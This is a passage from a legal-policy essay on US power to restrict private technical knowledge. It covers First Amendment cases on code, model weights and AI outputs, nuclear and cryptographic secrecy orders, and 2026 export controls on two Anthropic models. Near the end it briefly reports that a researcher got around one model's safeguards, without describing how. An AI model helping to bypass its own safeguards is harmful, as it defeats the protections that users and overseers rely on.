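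Bernstein sued, and the trial court held that the paper and the source code were speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It also suggested that the First Amendment covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about source code because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly declined to rule on object code. It also objected to the licensing procedure, which gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no meaningful review by a court.

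The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never did. The opinion binds nobody, though lawyers can still cite its reasoning. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, the case returned to the trial court, and the judge dismissed it in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled, and Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case, but both accounts are incomplete.

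*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is better authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing one of the programs, but needed a licence to put the software online. The trial court ruled for the government because it thought the code was mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. That holding still binds courts there. But the judges left the export rules in place and sent the case back, saying that a court should consider what the code can do when it weighs the government's interest.

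Rozenshtein cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. If code is speech, the government must therefore justify restricting it, but how strong the justification must be depends on whether the restriction targets the code's function or the ideas in it.

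### A research paper and training code

If the laboratory's engineers turned their training memo into a paper and wanted to post it online, the paper would clearly be speech. Mark and Scher conclude that using a classification scheme to stop its release would be a classic prior restraint. The government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government lacked such evidence because nobody had yet demonstrated destruction caused by AI.

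Even with evidence that AI systems can do serious damage, the government would still have to connect that damage to this paper. Someone would have to read the method, obtain the chips, train a model and misuse it, and none of these steps is certain. The government has a better chance under Warren's reasoning, since a cheaper training method also helps a country with the right industry to move faster. But his case involved a weapon whose effects everyone knew and a statute that named it.

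The attack report would just as clearly be speech, since people wrote it to tell other people what the model did. If it included working instructions for breaking into a particular network, the government could point to a more immediate danger than the training paper poses. The government would have a much weaker reason to suppress the general finding that the model can carry out such attacks, and the public needs that finding to judge the laboratory and its regulators.

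Mark and Scher's argument is weakest where they treat classification and prior restraint as nearly the same thing. They recognise that a secrecy label restrains nobody until the government enforces it. The government could do that by prosecuting people after they publish, instead of seeking an injunction. Courts would probably still apply strict scrutiny, which requires a narrowly drawn law that serves a compelling interest, but that standard is easier to satisfy than Stewart's test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups. However, the ruling covered speech coordinated with those groups, not independent advocacy, so it offers limited support for a ban on publishing to the world.

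Mark and Scher also suggest that research in a commercial setting may receive less protection. This seems doubtful, because the Supreme Court's weaker protection for commercial speech mainly concerns advertising, and a technical paper is not an advertisement just because a company employs its authors. A more practical problem is that most laboratories prefer to keep such memos private, so they have little reason to bring a First Amendment case. The challenge might have to come from an academic group or a departing employee.

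Training code is close to the software in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Engineers write it, discuss it and learn from it, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects it. The government would reply, as in *Corley*, that it is restricting a tool. That reply is hard to reconcile with a rule based on content, because if officials restrict code to keep readers from learning a secret method, they are restricting ideas. The government would have a stronger case for a rule that applied only to complete, working training systems and left people free to explain how those systems work.

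### Model weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights, by contrast, are not speech because people do not use them to exchange ideas. A weights file is a list of billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand without running the model or analysing it by computer, so it functions mainly as instructions to a machine. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's analogy that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works, but that does not make every padlock speech.

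He allows two exceptions. Restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable. And if someone distributed weights as a protest against regulation, the government would need an important reason, unrelated to suppressing the message, to restrict them.

The exception for users is the weakest part of his argument. He plays it down because most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. But Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that open-weight models are surging in popularity. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings, or a user who does not want a company to see their questions, may have no adequate substitute for the weights. The point about readability is also less decisive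 than it seems, because a ban on distributing a song would plainly restrict speech even though nobody can read the compressed music file as a list of numbers.

Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they overstate the support from *Bernstein* when they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. The panel left that question open, in an opinion it later withdrew.

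Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends regulation on a narrower ground, arguing that the government may restrict model weights because of the dangerous things they enable, whatever they express. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, has also published the opposing view that language models are a form of pure speech because they model expressive activity. The weakness of that view is that a model of an activity need not be an instance of it, just as a flight simulator imitates flying without leaving the ground.

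The argument that a weights file is Restricted Data, and therefore born secret, is strongest when the model can recite a nuclear document. But in that case distributing the weights is also most like distributing the document, which is speech. The government could more easily deny that weights are speech if it regulated them as a dangerous tool rather than as secrets.

### Model outputs

The legal status of AI output depends partly on who counts as the speaker. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), of the policy group TechFreedom, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that a legal system that recognises this is clearly better than one in which the government decides what AI may say. Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, disagrees because he thinks speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker, and a model is not one. He argues that outputs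 still receive some protection, but only the weaker kind that applies when the government regulates things that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model rights of its own, but expect them to protect text that a person produces with one. They also point to the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, even though the foreign senders may have had no First Amendment rights.

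Barthold's argument is weakest for the weapon transcript. Morland's article was unquestionably speech, written by a person for a magazine, and a judge still stopped its publication. Barthold's comparison of legal systems is persuasive against a general power to control what models say, but a rule confined to usable weapon designs would not create such a power. The same kind of rule is also a problem for Salib's argument. Limits on a loudspeaker's volume apply whatever anyone says through it, whereas a content rule would forbid answers on a chosen subject. Courts normally treat that as a direct restriction, and a reader's right to receive the information might then provide much of the protection that a speaker's rights would have provided.

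The argument about who is speaking also stops mattering once a person publishes the output. If the tester put the weapon transcript in an article, the tester would be the speaker, and a court would again face the questions raised in *Progressive*.

### Licensing weights with speech safeguards

Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. A court that later decided weights were speech would then have less reason to strike down the whole system. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The export rules in *Bernstein* lacked most of these.

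Vagle's approach is limited because safeguards cannot settle whether the government may refuse a licence at all. The Supreme Court developed many of these requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, to help officials separate obscene films, which the Constitution does not protect, from films that it does. If weights are protected speech, the government still needs a strong enough reason to refuse a licence, even if it decides promptly and explains the refusal well. If weights are not protected, the safeguards impose delays and burdens on the government that the First Amendment does not require, though they might also improve its decisions.

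Born secrecy would be particularly hard to fit into such a system. An author may have no official decision to challenge. Officials may be unable to explain a refusal without revealing the secret, and the developer's lawyers might need clearances, as the magazine's did.

### Whether classification could be a taking

Even if the First Amendment allowed a secrecy rule, the government might owe money under the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this requirement. Monsanto had given federal regulators research data in order to sell pesticides, and the law let them disclose some of it and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court found that this could be a taking of data Monsanto had submitted under an explicit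 promise of confidentiality, but not of data submitted after Congress changed the terms, because the company then knew how regulators could use and disclose it.

Monsanto complained that disclosure destroys a trade secret, whereas classification keeps other people from learning it. If a rule only barred publication, a company that intended to keep its training memo private would lose little and would probably have no claim. It would lose more if it could no longer license the method to another company, or if only employees with security clearances could use it. If the rule covered the model's weights and prevented the company from selling access to the model, it could lose most of the model's value.

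Courts usually judge restrictions of this kind by their economic impact, their interference with reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. The government often wins. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when federal rules banned the sale of objects containing eagle feathers, even legally acquired ones, because the owners could still keep and display them. A court would likewise find no taking if a laboratory could keep using its method internally. The laboratory would have a better claim if it had trained a model before Congress passed the restriction and could no longer use that model at all.

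The company would have its strongest claim if the government took the memo or weights for its own use, or passed them to a rival or contractor. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government owed compensation when it required farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop. Courts have not settled whether copying a file counts as the same kind of seizure, since the owner still has the original. The Court also contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, reasoning that permission to sell such pesticides is a valuable government benefit. An agency defending an AI law would argue that a powerful model is more like a pesticide.

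A claimant who won would normally receive money, but the secrecy rule would stay in force. Proving the amount could be difficult because evidence of a training method's value might itself be classified. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by writing a right to compensation into the statute, as it did for inventors in the Invention Secrecy Act.

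## Cases in which private nuclear and cryptographic work was restricted

The *Progressive* case was unusual because it went before a judge. In the other known cases, the government mostly restricted private technical work out of court, through permits, contracts or secrecy orders on patent applications. The fullest record is *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. Its appendix, by the Energy Department's chief historian, Richard Hewlett, is a history of the "born classified" concept.

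### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form at high speed to separate out uranium-235, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In 1960 several American companies approached the Atomic Energy Commission about starting research on the process. The Commission had reason to help them, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and US foreign policy favoured capturing the world market in nuclear technology. But a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide, which might help other countries make bombs.

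The Commission's usual tool was the access permit, whose holders had to accept the government's security rules. For centrifuges, the staff also wanted each company to hand over all the technical data it produced and to license its inventions to the government for a royalty. They saw that a company could avoid these terms if it did not want the government's data, because it would not need a permit. In April 1961 the Commission closed this gap on paper by applying the terms to companies whether or not they wanted its data. Hewlett sees the born-secret doctrine in this rule, although nobody at the Commission used the name. The rule made sense only if a company's own centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data. Companies could continue their research and earn royalties, but they could not freely share what they found.

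By 1963 the classification staff doubted that this was enough. A few companies had contracts abroad, and others were developing equipment for non-nuclear purposes that could also help produce bomb material. The staff drafted a further regulation, Part 26, requiring a permit to pass on privately generated Restricted Data. In the 1964 draft, they claimed authority over data from anyone, including people who had never taken part in government nuclear work. They also considered banning private exchanges of centrifuge data outright, but rejected the idea because it would have raised too plainly the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

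In 1965 Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department doubted that the Act covered private data. He thought Congress would have said so expressly if it had meant to take such a drastic step. Franklin Parks, the Commission's legal expert on the permit rules, conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit", but thought Barrett had ignored the circumstances in which Congress wrote the 1946 Act. The Justice Department eventually agreed to accept the regulation if the Commission deleted its references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published a draft in 1967, a committee of the New York City bar objected that Congress had never clearly considered private data. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for another study, and they never issued the regulation.

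This history weakens the claim that the Act's reach over private work was always clear. The Attorney General told the Commission in 1947 that Congress probably meant to cover private work, but he suggested an amendment to remove the doubt. Congress did not adopt one when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The agency that administered the Act then spent more than five years trying to put its power over private data into a regulation before giving up.

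### KMS and laser fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission about using powerful, short-pulsed lasers to produce controlled fusion reactions. The work had possible applications in hydrogen bomb design. The Commission again faced private research that it regarded as born classified, and it could not use Part 26 to deal with it.

The Commission returned to the no-fund contract, which it had used in the 1950s. The government pays nothing under such a contract, but the company agrees to limits on who may see its results. This avoided the dispute over the Act because the company's duty came from its own promise. The promise was not entirely voluntary, since a company that refused would have had to continue its work under the threat of prosecution. In the 1960s the Commission's general counsel had advised that a regulation requiring private individuals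 to sign such contracts would be "very unorthodox".

The patent office also restricted KMS's work. In July 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner, of the company's fusion business, applied for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. Three months later the office imposed a secrecy order, which lasted until October 1974, when the Commission's classification guide no longer required it. The office then refused the patent under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. The Energy Department supported Brueckner, and in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, the patent appeals court reversed the refusal because the pellets had other uses.

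### SILEX and an unnamed laser process

In June 2001, the US Energy Secretary classified SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing it with USEC, an American enrichment company, since 1996. The government did not have to uncover the work, because it was being done in an open commercial partnership. Classification restricted access to the technical details but did not end the business, and Silex Systems later licensed the process to General Electric.

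Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, at first described SILEX as the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information under the Act. It published a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, recalled at least one other case, involving technology similar to atomic vapour laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to pick out the wanted atoms from a vapour. He did not identify the inventor, the date or the outcome. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that officials had also considered some of KMS's technology classified.

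According to Weston-Dawkes, the department has also long approached people in the private sector whose work might need a classification review. He pointed to a public notice from 1972, in which the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to notify the commission once they had demonstrated a process. The Act imposes a broader duty on anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing special nuclear material or atomic energy. They must either apply for a patent or report it to the department. The department can see the invention either way, because the patent office must give it access to nuclear applications. The duty does not cover articles, and department officials told the House Committee on Government Operations that they could not require private citizens to submit data for clearance.

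The patent records suggest that the officials forgot many cases. In 1980 the department was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications, all of which contained Restricted Data. Such orders had lasted 11 years on average. Quist's date of 2001 can still be right if it refers to the first decision under the formal procedure for private information.

But a privately owned invention can still draw on government secrets. In 1963 the Commission's staff noted that many of the engineers developing commercial equipment had worked on its classified projects. Some of the 76 inventors may have done so too, and those who did would be poor examples of independent discovery.

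### The student's bomb design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to write a paper on how to design an atomic bomb. There is no good evidence for the often repeated claim that the government classified it. Neither Weston-Dawkes nor Siebert mentioned Phillips when they corrected the list of privately generated secrets, but they were speaking from memory, so the omission does not prove that the paper was never classified.

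The claim also overlooks the born-secret rule, under which an official could have told Phillips that his paper contained Restricted Data without making a new decision about it. Secrecy News similarly distinguishes new inventions from disputes with authors, such as Morland, over information the government already held and had classified. Without a record of a classification decision, an order or an injunction, Phillips does not belong on the list of people whose work the government restricted.

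### The 1977 letter to cryptographers

Cryptography had no equivalent of Restricted Data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had long dominated the subject in the United States. In the late 1970s, university researchers and companies began to produce strong codes of their own. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt these codes, or that academics would rediscover and publish its methods.

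In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the cryptography research. He warned that researchers who discussed their work could face prosecution under the export laws. The relevant rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, controlled exports of cryptographic equipment and technical information about it. Researchers worried that the rules might cover papers shared with foreign colleagues.

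Meyer could find the work without special access because he was a member of the institute and the researchers were publishing openly. The Senate intelligence committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that he had written as a private member and that no NSA official had prompted him. The letter therefore had no legal force and is not evidence of an agency policy. It could still frighten people, because its readers in 1977 could not know whether the agency supported it.

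The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said publicly in January 1979 that he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptographic research inside the United States or on exporting the publications, but he admitted that the export rules were ambiguous. The State Department issued a clarification in February 1980, but the House Committee on Government Operations still wanted the department to rewrite the rules to meet constitutional objections.

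### Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a device for protecting computers with a cipher. The foundation that handled the university's patents applied to patent it in October 1977, and the patent office showed the application to the NSA. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order, with no reason given. It forbade everyone who knew about the device from discussing it with anyone except agents of the US government, under threat of prison and a fine.

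Davida could not easily obey the order. He first heard of it by telephone, while students waited within earshot in his office. His department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material into a grant proposal. The order required him to name the report's recipients. He worried that he might have to prove that he had not leaked it.

The university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation for help, and newspapers across the country covered the story. The patent office withdrew the order in June. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He said that a middle manager had made the decision and the agency now sent such decisions to a higher-level committee.

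A National Science Foundation grant had supported Davida's research, which makes his case a weaker example of restricted private work. But the foundation is not a defence agency, and Davida had not agreed to keep anything secret. The House committee argued that the patent office had no authority to show defence agencies applications in which a civilian agency held an interest. On that reading, if the foundation held an interest in Davida's invention, he should have had more protection than a purely private inventor.

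At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received a secrecy order on a scrambler that would keep eavesdroppers from understanding radio and telephone conversations. They too had applied for their patent in October 1977. They said the device would be much cheaper than the scramblers already on sale. Nicolai went to the press and accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

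Inman said he had approved this order personally. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when it was uncertain. He also said the reviewers had used the new review procedure. But Nicolai's order arrived at about the same time as Davida's, before the publicity that led Inman to create the procedure, so he may have been describing a decision to keep the order in force.

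Inman insisted that Davida would have had no trouble if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. This was legally correct, but it meant that the government could silence researchers who sought patents and not those who only published the same ideas. Davida replied that most of any profit would have gone to the university, which could have used it to fund more research.

### Voluntary review of papers

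In a 1978 interview with the journal *Science*, Inman indicated that he would like authority over private cryptography similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear research. Meanwhile, he opened talks with academics, and the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to consider a voluntary system in which researchers would show papers to the NSA before publication.

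The House Committee on Government Operations reported that researchers already often sent manuscripts to the agency for technical or policy review. The agency tended to reply that it would prefer them not to publish but could not say why. Authors were free to ignore the request. The committee warned that the agency would lose researchers' goodwill if it objected to everything, and it asked the Justice Department to examine whether such reviews were within the agency's mandate and consistent with the First Amendment. In 1981 the study group recommended voluntary review, though Davida, a member, dissented.

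Research funding was another source of pressure. In 1980 the theoretical computer scientist Leonard Adleman asked the National Science Foundation to renew his grant. The foundation told him it would pay only for the part of his proposal that did not interest the NSA. A day later Inman telephoned and offered him NSA funding. Adleman said he would not accept it because he feared the agency might later try to classify his results and cut off his support if he refused. He stood to lose money for research he had planned to do openly, although nobody had ordered him to keep anything secret.

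### How many secrecy orders there are

The patent office calls a secrecy order a "John Doe" order if it covers a private invention in which the government has no property interest. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) suggested that these orders may be especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but it knew of none that had reached a court.

*Your patent sucks*, an online video about secrecy orders, gives the most recent total, 6,543 orders in force, and reports 18 new John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. These figures are less reliable than those for fiscal 2017, which the Federation of American Scientists (2017) obtained from the patent office.

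| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders on private inventions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | About 3,500 (in 1980) | 43 | House Committee on Government Operations |
| 2013 | 5,445 | 21 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 39 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 18 | *Your patent sucks* |

The 1979 figure for private inventions counts orders on applications that arrived without classification markings, a definition close but not identical to the later one. The total has grown mainly because agencies renew most orders every year and rescind few. In fiscal 2017 the patent office imposed 132 new orders and rescinded 28. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, so the total is not a count of silenced private inventors. These figures do not show how many of the orders now in force cover private inventions.

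An inventor under a secrecy order has few options. Withdrawing the patent application does not help, because the patent office holds that the order still covers the subject matter. The inventor can seek a permit to tell particular people about the invention, but it is difficult to find a buyer without first describing it. David Pelton Moore, who had developed an explosive bound with rubber, was negotiating with the United Mine Workers to finance its production when he received an order in 1956. The order lasted just over a year and ended the union's interest. In 1980 he still did not know which agency had requested it.

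Compensation was rare. The Defense Department told the House committee that it had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested. Defence agencies held that an inventor suffered no loss if the government was the only intended customer and did not use the invention. Inventors also rarely appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. They brought three appeals between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the patent office rescinded the order before the Secretary decided. Appeals may therefore have been more useful than their rarity suggests, although inventors may have appealed only in the strongest cases.

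### What the known cases can show

These cases show that the government has restricted private work, including work by people who did not set out to handle secrets. It could do so because the people involved disclosed their work. The centrifuge companies and KMS approached the Commission, while Brueckner, Davida and Nicolai submitted their inventions to the patent office. Investigators did not, in any of these cases, uncover research that its owner was trying to hide. The 1972 notice also relied on researchers to come forward.

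The cases cannot show how often private work is restricted. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, passed 4,829 to defence agencies and imposed 43 secrecy orders on applications without classification markings. That is about one order per 2,500 applications, but it does not measure how often private research is restricted, because much research never leads to a patent application. A company that kept a sensitive discovery secret would not appear in any of these records.

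The well-known cases also ended unusually. Davida and Nicolai attracted national publicity and were free of their orders within six months. Inventors who obeyed quietly may have waited much longer, as the 11-year average for the Energy Department's private orders suggests. Informal pressure is even harder to count. At the 1980 hearings, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of using the Atomic Energy Act was a more important weapon than the law itself. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, replied that this "may very well be true".

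The contract route is more relevant to an AI laboratory, which can avoid the patent route, because it does not depend on a content rule. If the laboratory wanted an agency's help, data or business, the agency could ask for secrecy in return, and the laboratory's promise could cover knowledge that no statute restricts. But the agency would have less leverage than the Atomic Energy Commission had over KMS, because it could not tell the laboratory that its research was already secret by law.

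## How governments have restricted private AI models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to stop a private company from offering two of its AI models to foreigners, without classifying anything. Export law restricts who may receive certain knowledge based on their nationality and location, and it can cover a laboratory that never applies for a patent or signs a government contract. Earlier in June, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a classified test for powerful models. The test is voluntary, but such a laboratory may have strong reasons to take part.

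### How export law reaches private knowledge

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and technology. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, even if nobody has written it down. The regulations apply regardless of who owns the information or paid for it. The owner can share it freely with Americans but may need a licence to send it abroad.

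Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts legally as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A software engineer in California on a work visa may therefore need a licence before opening a file on their employer's server. The rule does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Most technology covered by the regulations can be exported to most countries without a licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). "Classification" here does not refer to official secrecy. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's entry on the list, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

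Two exclusions protect open research. Unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research, including research by companies, if the researchers intend to publish them. The definition of fundamental research resembles the one in Reagan's 1985 directive and leaves out work the researchers have agreed to keep secret for proprietary or national security reasons.

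The first exclusion makes export law much weaker than born secrecy at stopping publication. Restricted Data remains controlled even after someone publishes it, whereas publishing unclassified technology normally ends Commerce's control over it. Export law therefore mainly restricts people who want to keep their knowledge private and sell it.

Commerce can also restrict a single company's exports. BIS sends the company an is-informed letter saying that it now needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are confidential, so a company's competitors may not know what rules it is under. As in original classification, an official makes a decision about a particular item, but the government doesn't have to own or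 control the item.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration created an export control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

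The rule came closer to a content rule for AI than any other US rule has. A private weights file would have come under control once training passed the threshold, even if no official had examined it. But the developer could have shared the file with any American, or ended the control by publishing it.

The threshold measured computing power because a developer can know that figure before training begins. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that computing power is a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does without putting it over the threshold. A laboratory that followed the advice in its own training memo might build an equally capable model that the rule did not cover.

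On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the Commerce Department was not enforcing any export control list entry for model weights when it acted against Anthropic a year later.

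### A classified test for private models

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The benchmarking process must include the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

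Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order requires the government to protect the developer's intellectual property and confidential information.

Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If an assessment is classified, the developer's staff would need security clearances to read it and could not publish its findings about their own model.

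Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The requirement did not contradict the order's text, but it is hard to reconcile with the order's promise of voluntary cooperation.

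### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days earlier. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as essentially the company's Mythos model with added safeguards. Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, was available only to selected organisations. According to Tech Policy Press, an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government.

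On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export either model or make it available to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

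The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that nobody can yet build a model whose safeguards cannot be bypassed, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

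Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because neither the government's evidence nor the report Anthropic reviewed is public. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. The government's account would be more convincing if the government had treated similar models the same way, but Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to do so. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting.

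Commerce partly relaxed the order after two weeks. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

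On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. The company was not known to have received an export order, but it had just seen the government's recent action against Anthropic.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, ending controls that had lasted 18 days. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, according to Engadget. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that Commerce had imposed the controls without consulting other agencies and had not been required to consult them, according to S&P Global (2026).

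### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to support cyberattacks gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

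A more basic problem is that both grounds concern exports. An is-informed letter can require a licence only for something that is already an export. Commerce therefore had to show that Anthropic exports something when a foreign customer types a question and receives an answer. Rozenshtein considers whether the government might be controlling the weights, the model's outputs, or access to the running model.

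The weights fit the definition of technology best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that these might include the people needed to fix the fault.

Customers do receive a model's outputs, and Rozenshtein thinks an output could arguably count as technology if it contains information necessary to build or use controlled attack software. This argument works for a usable attack tool, but most of what a model produces is not one. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter named the models themselves, without identifying any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they would help someone make.

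Commerce's own past statements weaken the remaining argument, which is based on access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, source code or design.

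The government's best counterargument relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of the model, the answers together may transfer something close to the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps foreign users inside the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export of software. A better answer is that distillation takes a deliberate campaign of questions. That risk might justify controlling customers who run such campaigns,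 but it does not explain why a single question from a tourist should need a licence.

Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, defends the government's position in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. She is right about the law's purpose, but a model can be worth controlling even if answering questions does not export it. Congress could change the law to cover that case.

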